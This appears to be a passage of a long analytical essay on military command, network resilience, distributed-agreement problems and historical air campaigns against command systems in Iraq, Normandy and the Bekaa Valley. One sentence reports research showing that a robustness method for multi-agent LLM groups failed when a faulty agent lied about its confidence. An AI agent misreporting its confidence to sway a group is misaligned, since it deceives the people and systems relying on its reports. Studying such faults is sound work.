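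Pre-delegation gives a commander authority to act but doesn't necessarily explain the purpose of the operation. The battalion's commander now has permission to destroy the bridge but may not know that the brigade's tanks will need it at noon. Under command by intent, an officer may see that destroying the bridge would serve the purpose but lack the authority to do it because headquarters has reserved the decision. A cut-off unit is best prepared if it has the authority to act and knows the purpose.

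Permission that takes effect after a period of silence also gives the enemy some control over its timing. The demolition is authorized after half an hour without contact, even if the cause is jamming or a broken radio. The brigade commander could add conditions, such as allowing the demolition only if enemy vehicles are in sight, but would then have to foresee the situation, which is the weakness of detailed orders.

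The two arrangements can look the same from a distance. A unit that keeps firing after its headquarters is gone may understand the purpose of the fighting, or it may be working through a list of targets it has standing permission to hit. This ambiguity complicates any judgment about Iran's provincial commands. The difference should appear when circumstances change and hitting the listed targets no longer helps, because only a unit that knows the purpose has a reason to stop or do something else. That moment is hard to observe in a war, but experimenters can create it by cutting a team's links and then changing its situation.

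## Mathematical models of networks and coordination without messages

Logic limits some of what a cut-off battalion can do, however good its officers are. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied simplified versions of this situation since the 1960s. They use network models to determine whether the survivors of an attack can still reach one another, and models of agreement and teamwork to study whether the survivors will act together, with or without working links.

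### How much damage a mesh can take

Baran tested the mesh layout on a simulated grid of 324 stations. He described each version by its redundancy, the ratio of its links to the minimum needed to connect every station. The simulated attack destroyed each station with the same probability.

A redundancy of about three was enough for nearly all the surviving stations to reach one another even after very heavy attacks, and extra links added little. But the grid held together only until the attack reached a certain level, and then deteriorated quickly.

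With every station intact, the links between them could be out of order about half the time without much harm, provided that each message could take any route that still worked. When Baran gave each pair of stations three fixed routes, even slightly unreliable equipment caused a marked loss of communication. Similarly, a battalion with three assigned radio channels is easier to isolate than one whose officers will try a neighbor's radio, a runner or a farmer's telephone.

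There is a simple formula for the breaking point if the links are random. Suppose each member of a large network has c links on average, to other members picked by chance. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, point out that removing members at random leaves a smaller network of the same kind, with fewer links per survivor. After a fraction f has gone, the average is c(1 − f). The large connected group disappears when this average falls to one. Below that level, a message spreading from member to member reaches less than one new member per step and dies out. Setting c(1 − f) equal to one gives the threshold:

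f = 1 − 1/c

A network with an average of two links per member breaks up after losing half its members, and one with an average of four breaks up after losing 75 percent. The same model gives Baran's score, the share of original members still in the largest group, at each level of damage. For a very large network with an average of four links, the figures are:

| Members removed | Links per survivor | Survivors in the largest group | Baran's score |
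|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 25% | 3 | 94% | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 31% | 9% |
| 75% | 1 | Almost none | Almost zero |

Removing half the members isolates only a fifth of the rest. Most of the fragmentation happens as removals rise from 50 to 75 percent, so an attacker who runs out of missiles halfway will have killed people and damaged equipment but left most of the survivors connected. In a small network, such as a brigade with thirteen stations, the breakup is more gradual and depends more on chance.

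The formula does not apply to a star, which breaks into isolated members as soon as it loses its hub. A star with 10,000 members has about two links per member, so the formula would wrongly predict that it could survive losing nearly half of them. An attacker who knows where the hub is needs only one strike, while a strike on a random member has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it.

### Random failure and attacks on hubs

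Many real networks have an uneven spread of links but no single hub. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks with 10,000 members and 20,000 links each. In one, the links were random, so most members had about four. The other grew one member at a time, and newcomers tended to link to members that already had many links. This produced a few hubs and a large majority of members with few links, which is called a scale-free network.

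When the researchers removed a random 5 percent of the scale-free network's members, the average path between members stayed as short as before, but it doubled when they removed the best-connected 5 percent. Random removal did little harm because it nearly always hits members with few links, and hardly any messages pass through them. In the random network, targeting the best-connected members was little different from removing members at random, because they all had similar numbers of links.

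They found the same pattern on a map of 6,209 networks that made up the internet. Removing 2.5 percent at random had no effect on path lengths, while removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled them. Removing about 3 percent, starting with the best connected, broke the map into fragments.

This contrast is more reliable than some of the exact figures. In the paper's simulation, the random network breaks up once 28 percent of it is removed, while the formula gives 75 percent for random removal with the same number of links. The formula agrees with earlier mathematical results, so the simulated figure is probably wrong. Estimates of how much random loss the internet could survive also differ. Cohen and colleagues put it above 99 percent, whereas *Network robustness and fragility*, which limits how many links a hub can have, gives a little over 80 percent.

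To remove even 3 percent of the internet map, an attacker would have to find out which networks matter and then take down nearly 190 of them, which is much harder than killing one commander. The model is also static. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, the loss of a busy router can send its traffic to other routers that can't handle it, so one failure may cause many more. But the model also leaves out repairs and new links, and the members of a real collective that loses a hub may agree on another within a day.

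Like Baran's score, these models leave out who has the authority to decide. The best-connected station in an army may be a telephone exchange whose operators command nobody.

### Two generals who cannot agree

Even when a path exists between two members, they may be unable to commit to acting together. Computer scientists illustrate this with a story about two generals, which Halpern and Moses analyze in detail in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have not agreed on a plan, and their only link is a messenger who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

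General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A cannot tell whether it arrived, so A will not attack without a reply. General B receives the message and replies, but B cannot tell whether the reply arrived and knows that A will not attack without it. B therefore needs a confirmation of the reply, A needs a confirmation of that, and so on. Even if every message arrives, neither general will attack.

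No exchange of messages solves the problem. Suppose some procedure worked, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other must attack whether or not it arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter procedure would work. Repeating this argument eliminates every message, which would require B to join an attack without having heard of it.

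The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level to this chain. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. They also prove that when messages can fail, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages.

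Another of their examples, the muddy children puzzle, shows why a public announcement is different from a set of private messages. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. If their father keeps asking whether they can prove they are muddy, they will keep answering no. But suppose he first tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. They both still answer no the first time, but each can then work out that the other must have seen mud, and both answer yes the second time. If he had told each child privately, they would have learned nothing.

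A commander who briefs all the battalions in one room is making this kind of announcement. A shared record, a store of messages, plans or results that members can read and add to, can have a similar effect. Halpern and Moses describe an idealized case in which each computer's knowledge is exactly the contents of a common memory, so anything one computer knows is common knowledge. A shared record can greatly reduce the number of confirmations a collective needs, but it also gives an attacker a valuable target to destroy or falsify.

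### What the impossibility result still allows

The theorem applies to reaching a new agreement after communication has become unreliable. It does not apply to what members knew beforehand, or to a clock they can all read. If the brigade's commander gathered the battalions the day before and ordered them to cross at five, they can do so without exchanging messages, because the order and the time are both common knowledge. Once isolated, they can still carry out that plan together, but they cannot guarantee that they will all make the same change to it.

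The word "guaranteed" matters because most armies would accept good odds. Suppose each messenger has a 50 percent chance of getting through. General A can send five with the same message and attack at dawn without waiting for a reply. A will then attack alone only about 3 percent of the time, when all five messengers fail. Halpern and Moses accept that this sort of coordination is possible under suitable assumptions about the odds of delivery. But *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that those odds are often hard to determine in the situations the story represents. They are even harder to determine when an enemy chooses which messages to block. For example, a jammer might let routine traffic through for a week, then block the message from headquarters that changes the hour of the attack.

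Delayed messages do less harm than lost ones. If messages always arrive but take an uncertain time, perfect simultaneity is impossible. Halpern and Moses show that members can still act within a short interval of one another, provided that everyone receives a broadcast within a known interval. Three battalions crossing a river can probably tolerate a few minutes' difference, but two aircraft timing their attack to the second might not.

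### Members who lie

The two generals problem assumes that both generals are honest. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examines how a group can agree when some of its members are traitors. A member has a Byzantine fault when it sends wrong or conflicting messages instead of falling silent, which is the mathematical counterpart of corruption as a form of attack.

In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can talk to one another. All the loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander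 gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which.

If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant has to attack. The first lieutenant must therefore obey an order to attack, whatever the second one reports. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by ordering the first to attack and the second to retreat.

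A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have at least two true versions each. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are honest, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision. This takes nine messages instead of three.

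A group generally needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so more than two-thirds of its members must be loyal. Tolerating one traitor takes four members, and tolerating ten takes 31. If an attacker's false members make up a third of the group, agreement can no longer be guaranteed, though they may have to lie in just the right way to prevent it.

This limit applies only when members cannot prove who said what. If everyone signs their orders and nobody can forge a signature, loyal members can agree however many traitors there are. The second lieutenant could not invent an order to retreat, and an attacker who wanted to forge one would have to steal the means of signing. If the commander signed two conflicting orders, the lieutenants could compare them and see the treachery.

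The limit also concerns choices such as an hour of attack, where a member cannot work out the right answer alone. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of AI agents often beat the limit on test questions. They built a method on this result, but Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that it failed when a faulty agent lied about its confidence.

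Unlike the two generals, the lieutenants in the basic model receive every message and know who sent it, but a real attacker can jam some messages and forge others. The procedure also provides only agreement, so thirty-one generals can still agree on a bad order from a loyal but badly informed commander.

### Focal points

People can sometimes coordinate without messages or a plan. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling used the term focal point for an answer that each person expects the other to expect.

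One of his puzzles resembles the situation of a scattered force. Two parachutists land in different places, each with the same map and no way to contact the other, and they have to meet quickly. The map shows several buildings and crossroads but only one bridge, so both should go to the bridge. The bridge only has to stand out to both of them, even if it is no better as a meeting place than the others. If the map had ten similar bridges and nothing else of note, they would have about a one in ten chance of picking the same one.

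Focal points depend on a shared background. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrived at Grand Central. Visitors who had come by air might have chosen somewhere else. This partly supports Boyd's argument for putting officers through varied situations together, since people with similar experience should find similar things obvious. But an enemy with the same map can also see that there is only one bridge and wait there. People can also converge on a focal point that is a bad place to be. For units that had orders before they lost contact, the most obvious focal point is usually the old plan, even when they suspect it is out of date.

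### Choosing between the plan and one's own scouts

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to analyze choices like this. They define a team as a group whose members want the same thing but have different information. Team theory is a way to find the rule each member should follow, given what that member can observe, to get the best result for the whole team.

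Suppose jamming has cut off the north and middle battalions from each other and from headquarters. Their standing order is to attack the enemy reserve in a quarry at nine. There is a 70 percent chance that the reserve is resting there, and otherwise it is at a farm. Each battalion's scouts identify the right place 90 percent of the time, and the two groups make mistakes independently.

If both battalions go to the right place, they beat the reserve, which is worth 1. If both go to the wrong place, they find nobody there, which is worth 0. If they split up, one of them meets the reserve alone and takes heavy losses. This outcome, called a clash, is worth −k.

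| What the battalions follow | Both right | Clash | Both wrong | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the plan | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Both follow their own scouts | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.81 − 0.18k |
| One follows the plan, the other its scouts | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.63 − 0.34k |

The 81 percent is 0.9 × 0.9, and the 18 percent is the chance that exactly one group of scouts is mistaken. The two rules are equally good when 0.81 − 0.18k equals 0.70, so k is about 0.61. If the loss from a clash is greater than that, the battalions should follow the plan.

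This can require an officer to act against good evidence. When a battalion's scouts report that the reserve is at the farm, they are about 79 percent likely to be right, even after allowing for the 70 percent chance that the plan was correct. The officer should still attack the quarry if a clash would be damaging and the other battalion is going there. An officer who has learned to use initiative may find this very hard.

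The two battalions do worst when one follows the plan and the other follows its scouts. Each does best by using the same rule as its neighbor, whichever rule that is, so two sensible officers can easily choose different rules. They need to agree on one before they lose contact.

They should also settle when to change it, because plans go out of date. If a clash subtracts 1 from the payoff, following the scouts has an average value of 0.63, so the plan is better only while its chance of being right is above 63 percent. Suppose that chance falls to 63 percent at ten o'clock. If both battalions switch to their scouts then, they lose nothing, but if only one switches, the average value drops to about 0.17. The rule "follow the plan until ten, then your own scouts" needs no messages, since both battalions have watches.

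The example also gives a rough estimate of the damage from jamming. If the battalions could compare reports, they would go where the scouts pointed when both groups agreed and follow the plan when they disagreed. Both battalions would then be right about 94 percent of the time, and they would never clash. Jamming therefore lowers the chance that both are right by about 0.13 if clashes are harmless, and by about 0.24 if clashes are harmful enough to make them follow the plan.

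The threshold of 0.61 holds only if it does no harm for both battalions to make the same mistake. If the reserve could reach the bridge while both were searching an empty quarry, that mistake would do harm too. If it did as much harm as a clash, following the scouts would always be better. Following the plan against the evidence is worthwhile only when splitting up is much worse than making the same mistake.

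This form of team theory also assumes that everybody knows the odds and that the enemy doesn't react to the rule. An enemy who learned of the standing order would move the reserve to the farm, and the plan would be right 0 percent of the time.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose both battalions rely on the same drone instead of separate scouts, and the drone is also right 90 percent of the time. Their signals are perfectly correlated, so the battalions never clash. Both are right together 90 percent of the time, so the average value is 0.90, which is better than following the plan or using separate scouts, whatever the penalty for a clash.

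But whenever the drone is wrong, both battalions are wrong, so joint errors rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault or deception disables many members at once because they are alike or depend on the same thing. Separate scouts are better than the drone once the penalty for a joint error exceeds 1 + 2k. If the penalty for a clash is 1, the penalty for a joint error has to exceed 3.

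Most real cases fall in between, since scouts from the same army have the same training and may fall for the same tricks. If the correlation between their signals is one half, the battalions clash 9 percent of the time and are both wrong 5.5 percent of the time. These figures cover only accidental mistakes. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools the drone can send both battalions to the wrong place on the morning of the crossing without jamming any messages.

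## The bombing of Iraq's command system in 1991 and 2003

Unlike the battalions in these examples, which know the odds they face, an air force attacking a real command system has to guess which buildings matter, who is inside them and where the cables run. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces and cities for 43 days from January 17, 1991, and began a ground offensive on February 24. The first plan for the bombing came from Warden, so the war is the best-known test of his theory of paralysis.

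The most thorough account is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by Eliot Cohen, a critic of Warden's kind of planning. His investigators had the coalition's mission records and many interviews but no Iraqi documents, a serious gap in the evidence about what went on inside Iraqi headquarters.

### Instant Thunder

On August 8, 1990, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander for the region, asked the Air Force staff in Washington for ways to retaliate if Iraq did something worse, such as seizing the American embassy in Kuwait. Warden's planners had started work the day before in a Pentagon basement. He called their plan Instant Thunder to set it apart from Rolling Thunder, the slow and costly bombing of North Vietnam. The plan called for six to nine days of attacks on 84 targets, all in Iraq, according to the U.S. Air Force volume on planning. It called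 for almost no attacks on the Iraqi army in Kuwait, because Warden expected it to withdraw without much of a fight.

Warden thought killing Saddam Hussein from the air would take luck. He wanted to isolate Saddam from his forces and from the Iraqi public by hitting 19 command and communications targets and replacing Iraqi television with coalition broadcasts. The target list also included ten power plants and transformer stations, partly because telephone exchanges need electricity. Although the plan was built around leadership, it had only five targets in the category for Saddam's regime.

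Schwarzkopf said the briefing restored his confidence in the Air Force, and for months the plan was his only offensive option. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted Iraq's tanks destroyed as well, so that Saddam could not threaten his neighbors again. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air forces in the theater, was much less enthusiastic, because the Iraqi army was in a position to invade Saudi Arabia and the coalition had few troops there to stop it. He doubted that he had enough aircraft to bomb Baghdad and halt an invasion at the same time.

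The planners in Riyadh, under Brigadier General Buster Glosson, greatly expanded Instant Thunder. They added the Iraqi army in Kuwait and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best divisions, as targets, and the air campaign became the first phase of a larger campaign that ended with a ground attack. By January the list of leadership targets had grown from five to 33. Glosson left an October briefing with President Bush understanding that the president did not support an open attempt to kill Saddam. From then on the stated aim was to disrupt the government and its communications.

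### What the strikes on leaders and telephones achieved

The U.S. Air Force counted a strike each time an aircraft released weapons at a separate target. Its investigators could sort about 35,000 strikes by target.

| Target | Strikes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi ground forces | 23,430 | 67% |
| Airfields | 2,990 | 9% |
| Air defense network | 630 | 1.8% |
| Telecommunications and military command | 580 | 1.7% |
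| Leadership | 260 | 0.7% |
| Everything else | about 7,130 | 20% |

Leadership and communications together therefore received about one strike in forty. These strikes used a disproportionate share of the best weapons, with over half using guided bombs or cruise missiles, and they were heaviest on the first two nights. The planners knew that the switching equipment in Baghdad's most important telephone exchange was on the top two floors, so F-117 stealth aircraft bombed those floors.

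The exchange stopped working, but the rest of the telephone system kept running. Iraq had coaxial cables, microwave relays and fiber-optic lines along similar routes, and computers that could switch traffic between them. A bomb could destroy a relay station but leave the fiber-optic line working unless it also hit an underground junction box. By the end of the second week the planners could see that the network had survived, which was consistent with Baran's simulations. They looked for cable vaults and for bridges that might carry cables, and their list of communications targets grew from 56 to 146.

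Just before the ground offensive, American intelligence officers still rated about 45 leadership and communications targets as operational. Saddam's general order to withdraw apparently reached his army in Kuwait on February 25. His speeches also stayed on the air, and Bob Simon, an American television reporter in Iraqi captivity, kept hearing them on his guards' radios.

The investigators concluded that the bombing had neither paralyzed nor broken the government. They thought it must have caused some disruption and had probably kept Baghdad from directing complicated ground maneuvers as they happened, but they could not estimate the effect even roughly. Their test was also fairly lenient, and they acknowledged that they would have had to call the attacks a complete failure if the goal had been to remove Saddam or cut him off from his army.

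How close the regime came to falling is less clear. After the war, Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south rebelled, and Saddam still had enough troops to crush them. The investigators thought the war had weakened his control but would not estimate how much the strikes on his palaces and telephone system had contributed.

An entrenched army is also a poor test of isolation, because a small fraction of the prewar telephone system was enough to run it. Until February 24, the Iraqi divisions in Kuwait could stay coordinated under the old plan by staying where they were.

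### Too few bombs or the wrong buildings

Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody really tried it. In *Baghdad*, Arkin (1997) counted only 330 weapons that hit the capital in 43 days, made up of 244 laser-guided bombs and 86 cruise missiles and weighing 287 tons in total. American aircraft had dropped about 15,000 tons on Hanoi in 11 days in 1972. Nothing hit Baghdad on 18 of the 43 days. In the first 24 hours, when a parallel attack should be most intense, ten bombs and 39 cruise missiles landed in a city of more than four million people.

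Tonnage is a crude measure when one bomb can be aimed at a particular floor, but the attack was light even by the planners' own standards. Glosson feared that politicians would stop the war within days, so his staff spread the weapons over as many targets as possible, assigning one or two bombs from stealth aircraft to a typical target instead of eight. Bad weather canceled many strikes. On February 13, two bombs hit the Al Firdos bunker, which intelligence officers had identified as an active command post. Families were sheltering inside, and by Iraqi accounts 200 to 300 civilians died. Schwarzkopf then insisted on reviewing every target in downtown Baghdad himself, and strikes on leadership nearly stopped for a week.

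A heavier attack would have helped only if the buildings had been in use. Arkin spent more than six weeks in Baghdad after the war, inspected virtually every target and found no concrete evidence that any leadership target was occupied when the bombs hit. Ministers and key staff had moved out before January 17 and taken their files and equipment. The Defense Ministry worked from a Ministry of Youth building. The president's office operated about 200 feet from a bridge the coalition bombed. The heaviest attack on a leadership target in the city came on the last day of the war, when 21 bombs hit the empty headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party.

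Saddam had long used couriers and face-to-face meetings for important orders. Missile launches, the flight of Iraqi aircraft to Iran and an attack on the Saudi town of Khafji all needed Baghdad's approval, and all went ahead. Warden argued that the bombing had left Saddam with a command system hardly better than the one Wellington and Blücher had at Waterloo, but they won that battle with such a system. Arkin replied that Warden was assuming Iraqis depended on electronics as much as Americans did.

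American intelligence agencies reached conclusions similar to those of Arkin's Iraqi informants, who worked for the surviving regime and had good reason to play down the damage. In early February the CIA judged that Baghdad's secure links to the army in Kuwait were only "moderately degraded", and the Defense Intelligence Agency found that Baghdad could still order missile launches from new areas even in the war's last days.

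So the evidence doesn't rule out that a much heavier attack on the right places would have paralyzed the government. But it suggests that the coalition was limited more by not knowing where to strike than by a shortage of bombs, since its planners had floor plans for buildings that the government had left.

### The air defense network

The attack on Iraq's air defenses had a clearer result. A French company had built the network, called KARI, the French spelling of Iraq backwards. More than a hundred reporting posts fed radar tracks to interceptor operations centers, which assigned targets to fighters and missile batteries. Sector operations centers directed the interceptor centers, and a national headquarters in Baghdad oversaw the whole network. Its designers had planned for modest raids from Israel or Iran.

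On the first night, F-117s and cruise missiles struck. Drones then flew toward Baghdad, imitating the speed and radar signature of attacking aircraft. They corrupted the network by filling it with false targets. When Iraqi missile crews switched on their radars to engage, fighter-bombers fired missiles that homed in on the radar signals. According to Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, most Iraqi radars could not detect stealth aircraft even before these attacks, and Iraq had too few missile batteries to give more than thin cover.

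Physical damage to the network was patchy. The sector center at Kirkuk was probably never out of action for more than a few days, and some links between centers lasted to the end of the war. At Tallil in southern Iraq, three bombs hit the sector center in two days and its staff apparently left. American inspectors found after the war that none of the bombs had penetrated the part where the staff ran operations.

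The U.S. Air Force nevertheless judged this part of the campaign highly effective, because the defenders mostly stopped hitting aircraft. Radar-guided missiles shot down or damaged eight coalition planes in the first six days and only five in the remaining five weeks. Iraqi crews kept firing, but without much coordination, which is nearly useless in air defense. Over the last four weeks they launched nearly 480 radar-guided missiles, and coalition pilots judged that only about 15 percent were being guided.

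Iraq's anti-aircraft guns and small heat-seeking missiles fared better. Their crews could fire at whatever came within range without being told where to look, and the weapons were too numerous to destroy. These weapons caused 71 percent of the losses and damage that enemy action inflicted on the coalition's fixed-wing aircraft. The coalition dealt with them mostly by flying higher, which made unguided bombs less accurate.

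Many of the unguided missile launches may reflect fear more than lost contact, because radar crews risked drawing a missile when they switched on and gun crews did not. The contrast between centrally directed weapons that failed and other weapons that survived therefore doesn't by itself show that central direction made the difference. The investigators attribute much of the attack's success to intimidation. They say the same of Iraq's fighter pilots, most of whom stayed on the ground until over a hundred aircraft fled to Iran.

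Differences in how quickly messages had to arrive probably explain much of the contrast with the government in Baghdad. An order to withdraw from Kuwait is still useful if a courier delivers it the next morning, but a missile crew needs to know where an aircraft is now.

### Dora Farms and the strikes of 2003

The United States began its 2003 invasion of Iraq with an open attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. Before dawn on March 20, two F-117s dropped four bombs on Dora Farms, an estate near Baghdad where American intelligence indicated he was, and about 40 cruise missiles followed. Saddam was not there, and American searchers later found no bunker. American soldiers captured him that December.

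In *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch reviewed the 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders that the United States acknowledged making during the invasion. None killed its intended target. The four strikes that its researchers investigated killed 42 civilians. The attackers relied heavily on intercepted satellite telephones, which gave a position only to within about 100 meters. In a city, a circle of that size can contain dozens of houses. The strikes are an unusually clear example of the problem Pape raised, that leaders are hard to find.

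The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), by Kevin Woods and colleagues, reconstructs the 2003 war from Saddam's side using captured records and interviews with senior officers, sources that were not available after the 1991 war. Williamson Murray, a co-author, was also the main author of the 1993 survey's report on air operations. Woods and his colleagues found that Saddam feared a coup or an uprising more than an American march on Baghdad, so he promoted officers for loyalty, required Republican Guard commanders to get permission to move their own units, and kept them from coordinating freely with neighboring units. The plan the commanders received in December 2002 for defending Baghdad consisted of rings drawn around the city, with troops falling back from one to the next on Saddam's order.

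On April 2, 2003, as American columns approached Baghdad from the south, the defense minister passed on a message from Saddam that this advance was a deception and the main attack would come from Jordan, to the west. General Raad al-Hamdani, whose corps faced the real attack, protested and was overruled. The chain of command worked, but the order it delivered made the defense worse. If American bombing had cut Saddam's communications that morning, it might have helped Hamdani defend the city.

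The theory of paralysis should apply to Saddam's army better than to almost any other, because it was close to the opposite of an army that commands by intent. But its officers had learned to wait for permission long before the bombing, so a unit's failure to move doesn't by itself show whether it had lost contact or had not been told to move.

### What caused the defeats

Iraq's army lost quickly in both wars, and several causes could each explain much of the result. In 1991, coalition aircraft bombed the troops in Kuwait for over five weeks and destroyed the important bridges on their supply routes. Many front-line soldiers were waiting for a chance to surrender or run. A far better-equipped force then attacked them, and Iraqi commanders had little freedom to respond. No comparable Iraqi army faced the same conditions with its headquarters and telephones intact, so nobody can separate the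 effect of the strikes on command from the effects of the other causes.

Air power's admirers tend to pass over this difficulty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict* (1992) quotes Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, who attributed the decisive victory largely to air power. Cheney may well have been right, but two-thirds of the strikes hit ground forces, which the Instant Thunder plan had mostly left out. Warden made the narrower claim that extreme damage to communications had made it very hard for Iraq's leaders to direct the war. That is plausible for the fast battles of the last few days, when divisions had to move and react, and the survey allowed for something similar. It is much less plausible for simple orders, several of which demonstrably got through.

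The timing of Iraq's withdrawal is probably the best evidence on the larger claim. Warden had expected attacks on Iraq's core to get its army out of Kuwait in six to nine days, and Horner had hoped the Iraqis would quit before the ground offensive. But Saddam did not order a general withdrawal until the fortieth day of bombing, which was the second day of the ground attack. Defenders of the claim can correctly object that the coalition never carried out Instant Thunder as Warden wrote it.

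The U.S. Air Force mostly adopted the favorable reading. Davis's *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* recounts how the 1991 air campaign became the service's template for Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan, and how its planners in the Balkans drew heavily on Warden's ideas about centers of gravity and leadership targets.

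## Jamming, sabotaged communications and strikes on headquarters

The attack on Iraq's command in 1991 may have hurt missile crews more than the government because the crews needed faster messages. If so, such attacks should do the most harm to forces that need constant direction from a center, and even more when the attacker takes advantage of the disruption before the members find another way to get their orders. Four other cases provide a rough check: the bombing of a German headquarters in 1944, the 1982 air battle over Lebanon that Warden cited, Israel's attacks on Hezbollah in 2024 and the war in Ukraine.

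### How jamming works

A radio receiver picks up whatever is on its frequency, so a jammer works by making enough noise at the receiver to drown out the message. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, which gives:

noise ÷ message = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (sender's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose a company calls its headquarters from 10 kilometers away on a 5-watt radio, and the enemy has a 500-watt jammer 50 kilometers from the headquarters. The jammer has 100 times the power but is five times as far away, so its noise arrives four times as strong as the message. If the company moves to within 4 kilometers, its message arrives stronger than the noise.

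With frequency hopping, both radios switch channels many times a second in an order the enemy doesn't know. A jammer covering 100 channels can put only 5 watts into each, and in the first example the noise falls to 4 percent of the message's strength. A directional antenna picks up mostly what comes from the sender's direction, so noise from elsewhere arrives much weaker. A cable has no antenna to pick up the noise. Radio silence prevents the enemy from finding a headquarters by its transmissions, and a force that already has a plan can do without radio messages for a time.

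### La Caine, 1944

Panzer Group West, a German headquarters under General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, was meant to drive the Allies back into the sea after they landed in Normandy on June 6, 1944. It moved into the grounds of a château in the village of La Caine. Its staff took little care over their radio traffic. British listening stations may have noticed the transmissions, and according to *The destruction of HQ Panzer Group West* (2019), a decoded German message confirmed the location early on June 10.

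That evening 61 bombers dropped 426 bombs, and 40 fighter-bombers attacked with rockets and guns. They killed at least 18 Germans, including the chief of staff and most of the operations staff, and wrecked the signals equipment. Geyr escaped with slight wounds. Field Marshal Rommel, his superior, had left less than an hour earlier.

Allied investigators later concluded that the attack had "completely disorganised" the headquarters, but it had much less effect on the German tanks. *Report No. 50* (1952), a Canadian Army study that draws on German war diaries, shows that Geyr's headquarters had officially commanded the sector for only about a day. The 1st SS Panzer Corps had in practice run the battle around Caen since soon after the landings, and Seventh Army gave it back the command early on June 11, so the gap lasted one night. The corps had been due to attack that night, which could have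 made the gap very damaging, but the Germans had dropped the plan by evening because the Allies were building up too fast.

The bombing may have had a larger effect the next morning. The 21st Panzer Division, one of those assigned to Geyr, ordered most of its units east of the river Orne to cross to the west bank, although those units were under another army's command. By the time Rommel's headquarters had sorted this out, the Allies had expanded their bridgehead past several villages. *Report No. 50* blames this on confusion over command and doesn't connect it with La Caine. Geyr's staff might have stopped the order, but because different armies were in charge of the two banks, the same thing could have happened without the bombing.

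The Germans also lost time because their control was centralized. At 4:45 a.m. on June 6, the western command asked for the armored divisions that the high command held in reserve. The Canadian official history recounts in *Normandy* that decisions began to arrive only at about 3 p.m., although nobody had bombed the high command.

The German army responded to the raid by giving command of the battle to a headquarters whose staff were already familiar with it. A prisoner told the Allies that an order soon banned headquarters from châteaux and required staffs to set up away from villages, well hidden from aircraft.

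### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

The Syrian pilots over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley had no equivalent of a nearby corps. When Israel attacked Syria's missile batteries there at 2 p.m. on June 9, 1982, the Syrians landed all their fighters so that the missile crews could fire at anything in the air. About twenty minutes later, the batteries were in serious trouble, and the Syrian command sent the fighters back up to disrupt the attack.

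*The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a study for the U.S. Air Force's staff college, explains that Syrian pilots followed Soviet practice and depended on ground controllers to direct them to their targets. Israel jammed the controllers' frequencies. Witnesses saw one group of Syrian fighters flying figure eights, apparently with no idea what to do next. This comes close to paralysis in the strict sense. The Syrians also used jamming, but the Israelis had frequency-hopping radios.

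The Israeli commander writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that his side shot down 26 Syrian aircraft in 40 minutes and lost none. His account also suggests that jamming was only part of the Syrians' problem. Their fighters flew too low for radars in Syria to guide them, and Israel had already destroyed the radars in Lebanon, so controllers would have had little to tell the pilots even without jamming. The Syrians also sent one formation after another along the same route, three to five minutes apart, which let the Israelis choose where to ambush them.

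Clary adds that Israeli missiles could hit an aircraft from any direction, while Syrian pilots had older missiles and had to get behind their target. Syrian warning receivers did not detect radar-guided attacks from the side. Syrian pilots had also been losing fights with the Israelis before the war, and no one attributes those losses to jamming.

The jamming did not have to last long. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), David Ivry, who headed the Israeli Air Force during the war, recalls that each fight took one or two minutes. A pilot who lost contact for that long might be shot down before regaining it.

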